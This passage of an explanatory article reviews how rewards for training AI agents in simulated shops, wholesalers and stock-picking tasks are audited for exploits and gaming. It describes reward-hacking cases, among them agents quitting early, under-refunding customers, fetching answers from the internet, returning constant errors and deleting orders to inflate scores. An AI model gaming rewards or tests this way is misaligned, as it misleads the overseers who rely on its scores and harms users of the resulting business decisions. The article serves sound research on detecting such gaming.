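4. The exploiter must score below every honest script. It averages 0.04, against 0.46 to 0.76 for the honest scripts that trade. Do-nothing has to be an exception, since no policy can score below zero.

All 36 combinations of task and seed pass, as do another 24 on two seeds that the researchers keep private.

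The fourth gate is weaker than the gap in scores suggests. The exploiter scores less than the absentee, so it may be earning almost nothing from trade, and its low score partly reflects how badly it runs the store. An agent in training is more likely to run the store passably and add one exploit. A stricter test would add each exploit in turn to smart-triage and check whether the score rises.

Scripts can also show which skills have little effect on a reward. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, compared competent and incompetent policies for nine parts of a simulated cross-border shop, using the same markets for each comparison. Pricing made a large difference. A policy that set prices from costs, competition and past sales finished with $144,069 on average, one with a high fixed mark-up finished with $93,806, and one that sold close to cost finished with $35,697. Responding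 to incidents that affected products, suppliers or routes made much less difference. The shop finished with $106,693 when the policy responded and $103,106 when it ignored them. A policy that waited for corroboration before responding did slightly worse than one that reacted to everything. An agent trained on final net worth in this shop would therefore have a strong incentive to learn pricing but a weak one to learn how to handle incidents.

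### Finding and closing exploits

The exploiter's methods came from an audit of 756 early trials of *StoreBench* and a search through the simulator's code. For each exploit, the researchers changed the simulator or the scoring, wrote a regression test (an automatic check that fails if the exploit works again), and added the exploit to the exploiter's script. The tests run whenever the code changes, and the exploiter retries every exploit at each recalibration.

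Many of the exploits were mundane. Continuity originally divided the windows attended by the windows played, so an agent that quit after 5 of 60 windows got full marks for continuity, and 16 trials ended with the agent quitting. Dividing by all the windows in the task cut the value of this exploit from 0.1 to less than 0.01. Ending the episode also cancelled every open order without a fine and left those orders out of the reliability rate. In 478 trials, the store escaped at least five obligations this way. An agent could benefit from this exploit without looking for it, just by having orders open on the last day. A final settlement now enforces every obligation that fell due.

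The refund reward was more tempting to exploit because any refund above the platform's minimum earned full credit. The best policy was to refund 80%, which let the store keep $10 on a $50 return without losing any reliability. Credit now rises with the share of the money refunded. Models still refunded too little in the final evaluation, but customers rejected the partial refunds, and the store ended up worse off than if it had paid in full.

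The audit also found faults that punished honest agents. Some payments included fractions of a cent. A default full refund rounded the amount up, so the payment provider rejected it as too large, while low refunds went through. Training on that version would have taught an agent to refund customers less than they were owed, even if it never tried to cheat.

Other researchers have automated the search for exploits. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes a project that used separate agents to find exploits, fix them and solve the tasks. The project found that 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks were exploitable. The *StoreBench* researchers also tried two search methods that take little compute on one task. The best of 300 random attempts scored 0.21, and the best of 300 attempts at step-by-step improvement scored 0.40, both well below the pass mark of 0.72.

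### Models, people and scripts

None of the seven language models tested on the shorter tasks matched the smart-triage script's score of 0.764. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came closest with 0.700, but it passed 49 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for smart-triage. The gap in earnings looks wider, since DeepSeek's business score was 0.614 and the most profitable script in each task gets 1 by definition. However, the published numbers are not fully consistent. A script with a business score of 1 should total at least 0.8 if it attends every window, but none averages that much. Either the scripts lose marks for attendance or the formula is incomplete.

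Eleven people with e-commerce experience ran the same store with the same tools and operation budgets, and averaged 0.708. This average includes three retries that replaced earlier results, two after coaching and one after a platform fault. If the earliest completed attempts are used instead, the average falls to 0.656, below DeepSeek's. Since only three of the 33 results differ, the retries must have scored about 0.57 higher on average than the attempts they replaced. The ranking of people above models therefore depends on these three retries. People have a clearer advantage in service, with a reliability score of 0.944 against at most 0.852 for any model.

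The order changed on the full-year task, where four models scored between 0.966 and 0.976 and smart-triage stayed at 0.764. The researchers ran this task with different agent software and more reasoning, so they cannot say how much of the change came from the longer period. The scoring also caps credit for profit at the level of the most profitable script, so the models' lead does not show whether they made more money. A developer training agents this strong would have to raise that cap for the reward to keep distinguishing good stores from better ones.

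### Training on the tested reward

The researchers then used the store to train Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task. Training took 1,080 episodes on five tasks lasting 7 to 15 days, none of which were evaluation tasks.

At first the model learned nothing. The scripts had shown that the reward separated good shopkeeping from mediocre, but a model that is just starting to learn needs a reward that separates degrees of bad shopkeeping. This model lost so much money that its business score was always 0, and attempts in the same group earned rewards too similar for GRPO to favour any of them. After four training steps, the researchers let the business score fall as low as −2 during training, so that a store with small losses ranked above one with large losses.

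On the eleven evaluation tasks, the average official score rose from 0.136 to 0.373. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain was 0.19 to 0.29, and the score rose in 31 of the 33 combinations of task and seed. The share of episodes that ended in profit rose from 3 to 72 per cent, on-time shipping from 65 to 89 per cent, and returns handled from 16 to 45 per cent. A calculation from the published components attributes about two-thirds of the gain to the business component, a little under a quarter to reliability and the rest to attendance.

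This is good evidence of real learning. Under the same conditions, the same model improved on tasks it had not trained on because it met more of the store's obligations. But its learning was fairly narrow. It rarely changed prices or restocked, and it placed fewer purchase orders than before training. Every task also uses the same store and catalogue, and the evaluation used the same three seeds as the training, so the result does not show that the skill would transfer to another business. The result also comes from a single run that the researchers adjusted by hand along the way.

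The trained model's 0.373 is also lower than the 0.463 of blast-list, a script that ships everything without making any decisions. Both averages use the same formula, tasks and seeds, but the software for the training study stopped the model after 150 turns. On average, it reached only window 47 in tasks of 60 to 90 windows. Full attendance alone would have added less than 0.03. If the model had also kept earning at the same rate to the end, it would have scored about 0.46, level with blast-list. That estimate is probably too high, since a store that seldom restocks will run out of things to sell. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which of the two would run the store better over a full episode. The turn limit is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the trained model and the rule-based checklist, which averaged 0.638 and scored higher on all eleven tasks.

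### What unsold stock is worth

A simulated business usually ends with unsold stock, and the value the reward puts on that stock can change what an agent does in the final weeks. Suppose that on the last day a shop has $1,000 in cash and 100 old jackets, bought for $10 each and priced at $20. The agent can do nothing, spend all the cash on 100 more jackets that cannot sell before the end, or sell all the old ones to a trader for $6 each. The table shows the shop's final value under five rules for valuing stock.

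| Value of unsold stock | Do nothing | Buy 100 more | Clear at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cash only) | $1,000 | $0 | $1,600 |
| Price tag | $3,000 | $4,000 | $1,600 |
| Cost | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| 85% of cost | $1,850 | $1,700 | $1,600 |
| 50% of cost | $1,500 | $1,000 | $1,600 |

If the reward counts only cash, the agent does best by clearing the jackets at any price it can get. If stock counts at the price tag, the agent can gain $1,000 by buying jackets nobody has asked for. If stock counts at cost, that gain disappears, but the agent loses $400 by clearing the old jackets, even if $6 is the most anyone will ever pay. If stock counts at half of cost, clearing is the best choice. That is right if the jackets have gone out of fashion but wrong if the shop could sell them for $20 next week, and no fixed percentage is right in both cases.

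*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) values unsold stock at cost. The agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, and its score is its cash plus the cost of every unexpired item it holds, whether on a shelf, in the warehouse or in transit. According to the instructions, buying stock is not by itself a gain or a loss. An agent therefore can't raise its score just by buying, and it doesn't need to sell off its stock before the end.

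The weakness of this rule is that dead stock keeps its full value until it expires. In one run, the model Kimi K3 kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, although some had stopped selling. On day 169, it ordered 80 more units of one of these when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. Products last at least 30 days, so the new units could not expire before the run ended, and storing them cost only about 20 yuan in rent. This was bad planning rather than gaming, and Kimi K3 had the lowest average score of the five models tested. But in the last weeks of a run, the reward would do little to train this habit away.

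Other benchmarks value closing stock differently. *Business Arena* values it at 85 per cent of cost and lets the agent sell stock at that price on any day, so the closing value matches what the agent could have sold it for. Bansal and colleagues write off closing stock that would spoil before projected demand could clear it. This is closer to what an accountant would do, though it depends on the projection. *Vending-Bench 2*, as described by Epoch AI, counts only the money balance at the end of the year.

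Small differences in these rules can have large effects. In one planning problem from *Factory-simulator* (2026), an environment for testing manufacturing decisions, a planner that valued leftover stock at 1.01 times its replacement cost ranked buying 176 units above buying 32. With a multiplier of 1.00, it ranked buying 32 units higher.

A developer can check how much recorded results depend on the closing-stock rule by rescoring them without that stock. *CEO Arena* (2026) does this for 216 results from competing simulated firms. Two of its agents, Astra and Sol, finished with more than $600,000 in cash on average and less than $1,400 in stock, so the rule hardly affected their final scores. Rescoring does not show how the agents would have traded if the rule had been different from the start.

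### Exploits nobody has found yet

An exploiter script can use only the exploits that somebody has already found, and training may turn up others. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited 147 environments before training teams of language model agents in them, but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some fixes repaired crashes or grading errors, but many closed exploits. The researchers found many kinds of exploit in the agents' attempts before they found them in the code.

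Closing one route often sent the agents to another. In one set of programming tasks, agents could recover the official solution from the project's history. After the researchers closed that route, agents fetched the solution from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts, and those attempts averaged 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. A regression test for the original route would still have passed. Zarov and colleagues therefore advise making sure that no copy of the answer is within reach, rather than closing each route as it appears. The refund fix in the clothing store follows the same principle of fixing the underlying property. It gave credit in proportion to the money refunded, which removed the threshold that made the exploit work. Raising the minimum refund from 80 to 90 cents would have left a smaller version of the exploit in place.

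They also recommend scoring trivial policies, such as always giving the same answer, and adjusting the reward until these policies score about zero. In one graphics task, an error was the correct result in 93 per cent of the visible test cases of one type. The three best scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and about four-fifths of each came from always returning an error. The best honest program scored 0.37. A developer could have found that flaw with a few lines of code before training began.

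The researchers audited the agents' attempts every one to three days during training to find exploits that earlier tests had missed. They looked for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning credit. They also reconstructed what the agents had built in the three best attempts in each environment.

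## Measuring skill separately while the agent trains

Auditing an agent's attempts can catch exploits, but an agent can also raise its reward through ordinary-looking decisions that hurt the business. To detect these decisions, a developer has to measure the whole business at intervals during training and keep the measurement out of the reward. Bansal and colleagues' work is useful here because it describes the training runs that failed in SMB Bench, their simulated produce wholesaler, as well as the one that worked.

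### A wholesaler with delayed consequences

The agent is the buyer for a business that sells 18 to 20 kinds of fresh produce to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. A run lasts 90 days. At 5 a.m. each day the agent starts a new conversation, with no memory of the day before except its notebook. It can make up to 60 tool calls to search the sales records, compare suppliers' quotes, order cases and update its notes. It also chooses which customers to protect with a standing order, under which the simulator buys their missing goods at the local market at 6 a.m. The rest of the day follows fixed rules.

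Mistakes in this business take time to show. The sales records leave out what shoppers would have bought if the shelf had not been empty, so a product that keeps running out looks less popular than it is. Restaurants that receive short deliveries order less in later weeks, and the wholesaler loses two-thirds of a customer's orders after three weeks of deliveries that are 10 per cent short. Emergency purchases keep customers supplied but use up cash that the buyer needs for new stock.

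Each of six businesses runs under three conditions, which look identical to the agent on the first morning. Customers do not react to short deliveries in normal quarters, but they do in customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters. In supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21.

The simulator grades the agent once, at the end, on the change in the value of the business:

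profit = R − C_sold − C_waste − C_short − C_ops − C_lost.

R is revenue after refunds, and C_sold is the cost of the goods sold. C_waste covers produce that spoiled, failed inspection or will spoil before anyone buys it. C_short is the 5 per cent compensation on short deliveries, C_ops covers fees, storage, interest and overheads, and C_lost is the reserve for orders that disappointed customers will no longer place. Stock counts as an asset until the business sells it or writes it off, so the cost of each case enters the equation exactly once.

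Three reference policies provide a scale for judging earnings. The fixed buying rule uses the past 14 days of sales to order enough stock from the cheapest supplier to last until a day and a half after the next delivery. It earns $6,412 per quarter on average. A scripted expert, which combines orders to save on delivery fees and protects every customer from the first day, earns $10,795. A solver with perfect information about the future earns $16,923, which no real buyer could be expected to match.

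Without these figures, a profit of $5,000 might look like competence. Bansal and colleagues tested 16 finished models, and only three beat the fixed rule on average. The best, GPT-6 Astra, beat it by $1,337. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models ran a software start-up for 500 simulated days. Three models finished their best runs with more than the $1 million they started with, but none matched a rule-based script.

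### The onion experiment

Before training on whole quarters, Bansal and colleagues tried to teach the agent a single skill, restocking onions while allowing for demand that goes unseen when shelves are empty. The agent made one morning's onion decision at a time, and its reward depended on how the margin from that decision compared with the fixed rule's. The reward rose reliably on the training business, but the value of the business fell over the full 90 days, and the gains did not transfer to other stores.

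The researchers traced the problem to connections that the onion reward left out. A supplier charges a delivery fee when the whole order is below a minimum weight, so the true cost of an onion order depends on what else is on the truck. Stock also ages, so an extra case today can leave tomorrow's onions unsold until the shop has to mark them down or throw them away. All products also share the same cash. If too much of it is tied up in onions, there may not be enough when the simulator has to buy lettuce for a restaurant at 6 a.m. The restaurant then gets a short delivery and starts to order less.

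The onion reward encouraged large orders of one item, and some deliveries didn't fit in storage. The warehouse refused 306 cases in one quarter. That figure comes from early prototypes trained on examples, so it shows how bad the problem could get, not necessarily what the reward-trained agent did.

The experiment compares the same agent before and after training, but Bansal and colleagues report only that reward rose and value fell, not by how much. They also publish no full curves for this experiment, so readers cannot tell whether the business improved before it declined, or whether stopping early would have helped.

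They fixed this by grading everything up to the end of the quarter. They took archived runs by stronger models, restored the simulator to a morning between days 60 and 85, and had the agent play the remaining days four times. Each attempt started with the same stock, cash and customers and faced the same later random events, so differences in final profit came from the agent's decisions.

In one group of attempts starting from day 80 of a normal quarter, the attempt with the highest operating gain, $7,135, had ordered 3,458 kg of produce in the last five days, and $808 of its closing stock was unsaleable. Its final profit was $6,276, below the archived run's $6,576. A reward for operating gain would have favoured this attempt, but the full grade ranked it below the archived run.

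Grading the whole quarter adds the omitted costs to the reward, but it also means that the same formula serves as both the reward and the measure of competence. If the profit equation leaves something out, such as damage to a supplier relationship, neither will reflect it. A developer who uses this fix therefore also needs measures that are not part of the reward.

### How a crash can reward bad survivors

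The next failure came from how training compared attempts. In one run, the reward was the quarter's profit in thousands of dollars. Each attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces its actions, was its reward minus the average reward of the other three attempts. An attempt that crashed, because of a malformed tool call or an overlong answer, counted as a loss of about $65,000.

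Suppose three attempts finish with losses of $20,000 and the fourth crashes, scoring −65. For each finished attempt, the other three average (−20 − 20 − 65) / 3 = −35, so its advantage is −20 − (−35) = +15. If all four had lost $20,000, every advantage would have been zero. The crash makes training reinforce everything the finished attempts did, including the purchases that lost the money. It also makes the differences between them small relative to the advantage they share. If one had earned $750 more than the other two, its advantage would be only 1 point higher than theirs.

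In the actual run, the 26 attempts that survived a crash in their group had an average advantage of +15.32, though some had earned over $3,000 less than the archived run. Over six updates, average output grew from 4,181 to 10,506 tokens (pieces of words) per call, and the share of attempts that reached the end of the quarter fell from 100 to 50 per cent. Bansal and colleagues suggest the crash penalty as a plausible explanation. An attempt with very long outputs that stayed just within the limit got a large advantage whenever another attempt in its group crashed. Training would then make long outputs more common, and more of them would exceed the limit.

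The evidence has limits. The last two updates started from earlier mornings, between days 35 and 59, which left more days in which to crash. On the first four updates, where a comparison run used identical starting points, completion fell to 69 per cent, against 94 per cent in the comparison run. With 16 attempts per update, that is 11 completions against 15. The two runs differed in both the reward and how they calculated the advantage, so although the arithmetic of the penalty is certain, the comparison does not show how much of the drop it caused.

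The comparison run used a simpler reward of 1 if the attempt finished and beat the archived run's profit, and 0 otherwise. A crash therefore gets the same reward as a poor result. If one of the four attempts in a group succeeds, its advantage is +3 and the others get −1. If none succeeds, all four get zero and the agent learns nothing from them. No attempt succeeded in seven of the 16 groups, and all four succeeded in one more, so half the groups gave no training signal.

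Another fix keeps the graded reward. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO can reinforce a failed attempt only because the rest of its group did worse. Its method stops the group average from falling below a minimum for acceptable work. If break-even were the minimum in the example, the three survivors would have advantages of −20 and the crash −65, so training would discourage all four. The paper's experiments trained models to judge answers to maths and coding problems, where acceptable work is easier to define. For a wholesaler in a supplier crisis, losing only $3,000 may be a good result, and a minimum of zero would discourage even its best attempts.

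*StoreBench* had the opposite problem, with a floor so high that all bad attempts scored the same. In both cases the reward correctly ranked good shops above bad ones, but it put the wrong distance between bad results.

### One test on a sealed business

The researchers trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B on the simpler reward for four updates. They had held out one business for a single test at the end. In that test, they ran the model for 12 quarters with its original weights and 12 with its trained weights, under identical instructions.

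| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the effect of stock-outs | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Next order after a long stock-out, relative to the product's average | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Quarters with every customer protected from the start | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Times it cancelled protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The agent already understood stock-outs, and training hardly changed that, but after training it stuck to its decisions. The $1,489 profit gain could be due to chance, and the agent still lost money.

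One pair of quarters fits the idea that fewer reversals prevent large losses. In a supplier-shock quarter, the untrained agent misread an ordinary onion order, cancelled protection 31 times in two days, left customers 441 kg short and lost $13,913. With the same random seed, the trained agent lost $3,182. This pair accounts for 60 per cent of the total gain across all 12, so the overall result could easily have come out differently.

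The audit of purchases shows that the agent had not learned to avoid unnecessary emergency purchases. About 90 per cent of its emergency spending took place when it could have bought the same goods from a wholesaler on credit. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the cause was an instruction to keep stock low, combined with slow deliveries from the reliable suppliers. The training may also have contributed. No attempt began before day 60, so the agent never practised building up stock in the first two months.

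Separate measurements also kept the researchers from giving training too much credit. On the business they used to choose their settings, average profit rose by $11,018 between the first version of the system and the last. Better instructions added $9,815 before any training, and the trained weights added $1,203. These averages count each unfinished quarter as a $25,000 loss, so part of the gain from better instructions came from the agent finishing more often. Among finished quarters alone, the average still rose from about −$3,900 to about +$3,600 before any training. A developer who compared only the first and last versions would have attributed the gain to training, even though most of it came from a few paragraphs of instructions.

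The selection rule the researchers had declared in advance picked the untrained agent, despite the trained agent's extra $1,203. They tested both agents on the sealed business anyway. If they had followed the rule and tested only the untrained agent, they would have missed the drop in reversals.

### Knowing, acting and profiting

The sealed test distinguishes between recognising a problem, acting on it, and making money by doing so. A single profit figure combines all three, even though an agent that succeeds at one may not succeed at the next.

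The gap between recognising a problem and acting on it is clearest in the models' written diagnoses. Bansal and colleagues found 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had recently run out of a product and written a note to stock more of it. The models raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers reran those episodes with the planned orders placed, the value of the quarter rose by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of sales, so the plans were profitable.

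Customer losses follow the same pattern. Short deliveries drove customers away in 323 quarters. The nine models studied wrote down the connection in 69 of them, and then protected all six customers within three days in only 12 of those. xAI's Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted on it within three days.

An agent's actions can be just as misleading when viewed alone. Claude Fable 5.1 extended its protection by 13 percentage points between days 14 and 88 of customer-loss quarters and by 26 points in normal quarters, where short deliveries did no harm. Without the normal quarters as a control, an evaluator could mistake this general drift for a response to the losses.

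*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) scores all three separately. The agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions change: demand, freight prices, product quality, the health of a supplier, congestion at a port and the state of a canal. The agent sees only symptoms, such as ships waiting longer for a berth. Each week it places an order and must write down its reasons. Sea freight costs $4 a unit, air freight $15 and a missed sale $20, so responding early costs much less than responding late.

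Their skill score places the agent between two reference policies:

skill = (cost of simple rule − agent's cost) / (cost of simple rule − cost of informed policy).

The simple rule orders up to a fixed level and ignores all symptoms. The informed policy uses the same observations as the agent to calculate the probability of each hidden condition, then picks the order that does best across about 200 simulated futures. In one case the simple rule cost $9,101, the informed policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, the model saved $562 and the informed policy saved $2,169, so the model's skill was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. The same formula works for the wholesaler with profit in place of cost. GPT-6 Astra would score 0.31 there, with the fixed rule at 0 and the scripted expert at 1.

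To measure what the agent knows, a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) reads the reasons the agent gives each week and records which conditions the agent names as problems. The knowing-doing rate is the share of weeks with a correct diagnosis that still end with too little stock to meet demand. A high rate means the agent often runs out of stock despite having identified the problem.

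| Model | Problems detected | Skill | Stock-outs in diagnosed weeks | Stock-outs in undiagnosed weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually within a week, yet two of them did worse than a rule that detects no problems. The knowing-doing rate does not explain the difference, because Grok had the lowest rate but one of the worst skill scores. Deb and Krishnan warn against ranking models by it. Diagnosed weeks had more stock-outs than undiagnosed ones for every model, since the worst weeks are the easiest to notice and the hardest to get through. The rate also does not capture overspending. DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in its freight rate for four weeks, flying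 in goods and ordering 80 units when it was selling about 20 a week. It kept more stock than it needed, and its skill score for that run was −1.45.

Deb and Krishnan's evidence supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the models fail mainly in acting. Their informed policy uses the true probability that each problem will start, persist or end, while the models get only a description in words. A model can correctly name port congestion but misjudge how long it will last, and the detection score does not capture this failure of knowledge.

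Reading beliefs from text also has limits, because many companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning. Bansal and colleagues examined 91 stocking decisions for which GPT-6 Astra's or GPT-6.1 Sol's notebook gave a reason for holding back. None of the summaries included that reason. DeepSeek's full reasoning included the notebook's reason in 43 of 45 cases. An evaluator who relied on the summaries would have underestimated what the models knew.

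### What to log at each checkpoint

Before training starts, the developer should fix the instructions, the test businesses and the rule for choosing a final version, and score the untrained agent and the reference policies. The developer should also keep one business sealed until the end so that it never becomes a target. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent at some point in training), the developer can record the following:

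| What to log | Example from the wholesaler | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Share of attempts that beat the archived run | Whether training is working on its own terms |
| Competence measure | 90-day profit on a business not used in training, compared with the scripts | Reward gains that cost the business money elsewhere |
| Recognition | Share of stock-outs whose effect the agent notes | Whether a poor decision came from ignorance |
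| Action | Cancelled protection, orders after a stock-out | Whether the agent does what it has worked out |
| Side costs | Refused cases, spoilage, emergency purchases | Where the profit is going |
| Completion and length | Attempts finished, tokens per call | Low scores that come from unfinished work |
| Uninformative groups | Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward | Whether the agent has anything to learn from |

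Profit is the most important of these measures and the slowest to show a change. With twelve quarters, evaluators can reliably detect a profit difference only if it is about $2,300 or more, so the counts of actions and side costs will often change visibly first.

*StoreBench*'s training stalled because of groups like those in the last row. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO across many checkpoints and finds that relative test performance was lower when more problems had only failed attempts (a correlation of −0.86). A run with few informative groups can have a flat skill curve without any gaming, though the correlation does not prove that the failures caused the poor performance.

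### Patterns that suggest gaming

The strongest warning is a competence measure that rises with the reward and then falls while the reward keeps rising. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in models trained to answer medical questions. The reward came from a cheap model judge that graded answers using a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, graded the same answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31 per cent, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent.

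Yang and colleagues look only at how the gap changes, not at its size. A judge that is always too generous raises its whole curve by the same amount, which cannot make the other curve turn down. An accounting rule that always overvalues stock by the same sum would not affect the test either. The test fails if the outside measure becomes less accurate as the agent changes, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves alone cannot rule this out.

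A more sensitive version looks only at the agent's new gains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that their training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share that three stronger judges all rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with a weak training judge but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a strong one. A comparable check for the onion agent would track the extra cases it had started to order and count how many the warehouse refused or threw away.

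In all four main runs, the training reward peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, so it gave no sign of when to stop training. The researchers also tested a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the grading criteria in view, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. Within each run, this signal correlated with the stronger judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of where those scores peaked. It requires written criteria, so it can't be computed when the agent is graded only on profit.

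The outside judges had the same weakness as the reward because they used the same list of criteria. Even after training with the strong judge, judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. A competence measure built from the same list as the reward can therefore show progress that judges without the list would not recognise.

### Patterns with innocent explanations

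A score sometimes falls because the model doesn't finish its answers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, and logged its accuracy without rewarding it. Accuracy fell from 50 to 7 per cent as the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90 to 11 per cent. Responses had grown to the 256-token limit, which cut off the answer at the end. On the roughly 35 questions it did answer, the model was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent before. The reward had gone wrong, but an evaluator who saw only the accuracy figure would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost its legal ability. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would show whether it could still answer.

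In the similar case of the wholesaler, Bansal and colleagues trained a model to copy the actions of the most profitable buyers, and its error in predicting those actions fell from 0.499 to 0.273. The model then ran the business itself from day 60 in 24 attempts. Of these, 17 ended early, mostly because of malformed tool calls, and none beat the archived run. In the seven attempts that finished, it did at least as well as the model it started from, though seven is too few to show an improvement. Reporting results separately for all attempts and for finished ones shows this difference.

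A reward above the agent's real progress can also come from honest mistakes. In a task from *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), an agent checks orders against delivery records, and its score is the share of listed orders that it marks as complete. One scripted agent checked three of six orders, deleted the rest from the list and scored 100 per cent. Another worked through all six, got half of them wrong and also scored 100 per cent. When Kezendirane restores the deleted orders and recalculates the scores, the first agent's drops to 50 per cent and the second's stays at 100. Among 60 unscripted attempts by a small model, 29 had inflated scores through honest failure and 12 through manipulation, so an evaluator who treated every inflated score as manipulation would have been wrong in 29 of 41 cases.

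Evaluators also need a control when reward and skill both rise, because the reward may not have taught the skill. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a language model on maths problems with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on unseen problems started at 13.5 per cent and rose by an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, reaching 57 per cent in the best run. A slightly earlier version of the same model gained only 2.9 points from the same answers and rewards. They argue that training can bring out an ability the model already has, even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right.

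A developer can test for this by repeating the training with random rewards and comparing the gains. Mao and colleagues' results vary too much for one such run to be enough. Repeating a short training run has a modest cost. The four updates on the wholesaler cost about $606 in computing, so five random-reward copies would cost roughly $3,000.

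## Telling skill from luck when profits are noisy

In the maths experiment with random rewards, the researchers added the randomness on purpose, but financial markets are already noisy. A share can rise because of news that nobody could have foreseen, so an agent that bought it for a bad reason still makes a real profit, and training reinforces the bad reason along with the purchase. This can happen even if the reward records every profit correctly and has no loophole.

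Suppose a careful method of choosing shares earns, on average, 0.5 percentage points more over ten days than a careless one, and the return on each choice has a standard deviation of 5 points. The careless choice does better in 47 per cent of single comparisons. The careful method's average lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 800 independent comparisons, and a year contains only about 25 non-overlapping ten-day periods. Comparing more shares within each period adds only some information, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

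More training on the same market data doesn't average out this luck. Developers can rerun a simulated shop with new random customers, but they have only one history of a real market. A share that rose by luck in March rises again every time the agent trains on that month, so the agent can raise its reward by learning which shares did well that year.

### Measuring return and risk

Excess return is a portfolio's return minus that of a benchmark, usually a share index. Subtracting the index's return removes gains that the whole market shared, but not gains from taking more risk. Shares that move 1.5 times as much as the index gain 6 per cent when it gains 4, which is an excess return of 2 percentage points without any skill in choosing them. When the index falls 4 per cent, the same shares fall 6, and the excess return is minus 2 points.

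The Sharpe ratio compares return with risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns.

The risk-free return is what the money would earn in something like government bonds. A strategy that beats it by an average of 0.1 per cent a day, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1. Analysts usually annualise a daily ratio by multiplying it by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days, which gives about 1.6 here. Lo (2002) warns in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that the monthly equivalent, multiplying by √12, is not valid in general. He adds that the ratio is only an estimate, because nobody observes a strategy's true average return or true risk.

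### Training on stock returns

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the clearest experiment on noisy profits, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to pick Chinese shares. Each morning the model received about 30,000 tokens of news, market data and comment, and one of 15 investment styles, such as "dividend detective" or "turnaround specialist". It then wrote its reasoning and chose a portfolio. The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus that of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, with a further 0.3 points deducted for trading costs. Training used GRPO, which compared eight attempts at each prompt.

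The training data ran from July 2024 to June 2025, and the test covered July to October 2025. The researchers also tested the model on US shares over the same four months, without training on them. They recorded returns and a reasoning score. For the score, a model judge rated from 0 to 1 how well the news, the reasoning and the decision fitted together. One version of the agent trained on returns alone. Two others also earned reward for their reasoning, either as a fixed bonus or as a factor that scaled the return.

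| | Chinese return | Sharpe ratio | Reasoning score | US return | Sharpe ratio | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 17.91% | 3.31 | – | 10.43% | 2.42 | – |
| Untrained model | 32.60% | 2.79 | 0.897 | 16.90% | 2.18 | 0.774 |
| Trained on returns alone | 37.62% | 3.03 | 0.437 | 12.63% | 1.71 | 0.659 |
| Fixed reasoning bonus | 39.38% | 3.07 | 0.956 | 11.40% | 1.47 | 0.758 |
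| Return scaled by reasoning | 37.76% | 3.04 | 0.974 | 15.34% | 1.95 | 0.777 |

Training on returns alone raised the return on Chinese shares by 5 points but lowered the return on US shares by more than 4 points. It also halved the reasoning score and raised the share of output that the researchers classed as hallucinated from 2 to 23 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had become a "momentum machine" that memorised past winners and invented reasons for buying them.

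The fall in the reasoning score is good evidence that the explanations got worse, because that score was not part of this version's reward. But worse explanations don't necessarily mean worse decisions. The model may have stopped writing careful reasons because nothing rewarded them. Its gains on Chinese shares also came from months it had not trained on, so it had learned more than which shares rose during the training year. It may have learned something useful about Chinese companies, or the previous year's winners may have kept rising.

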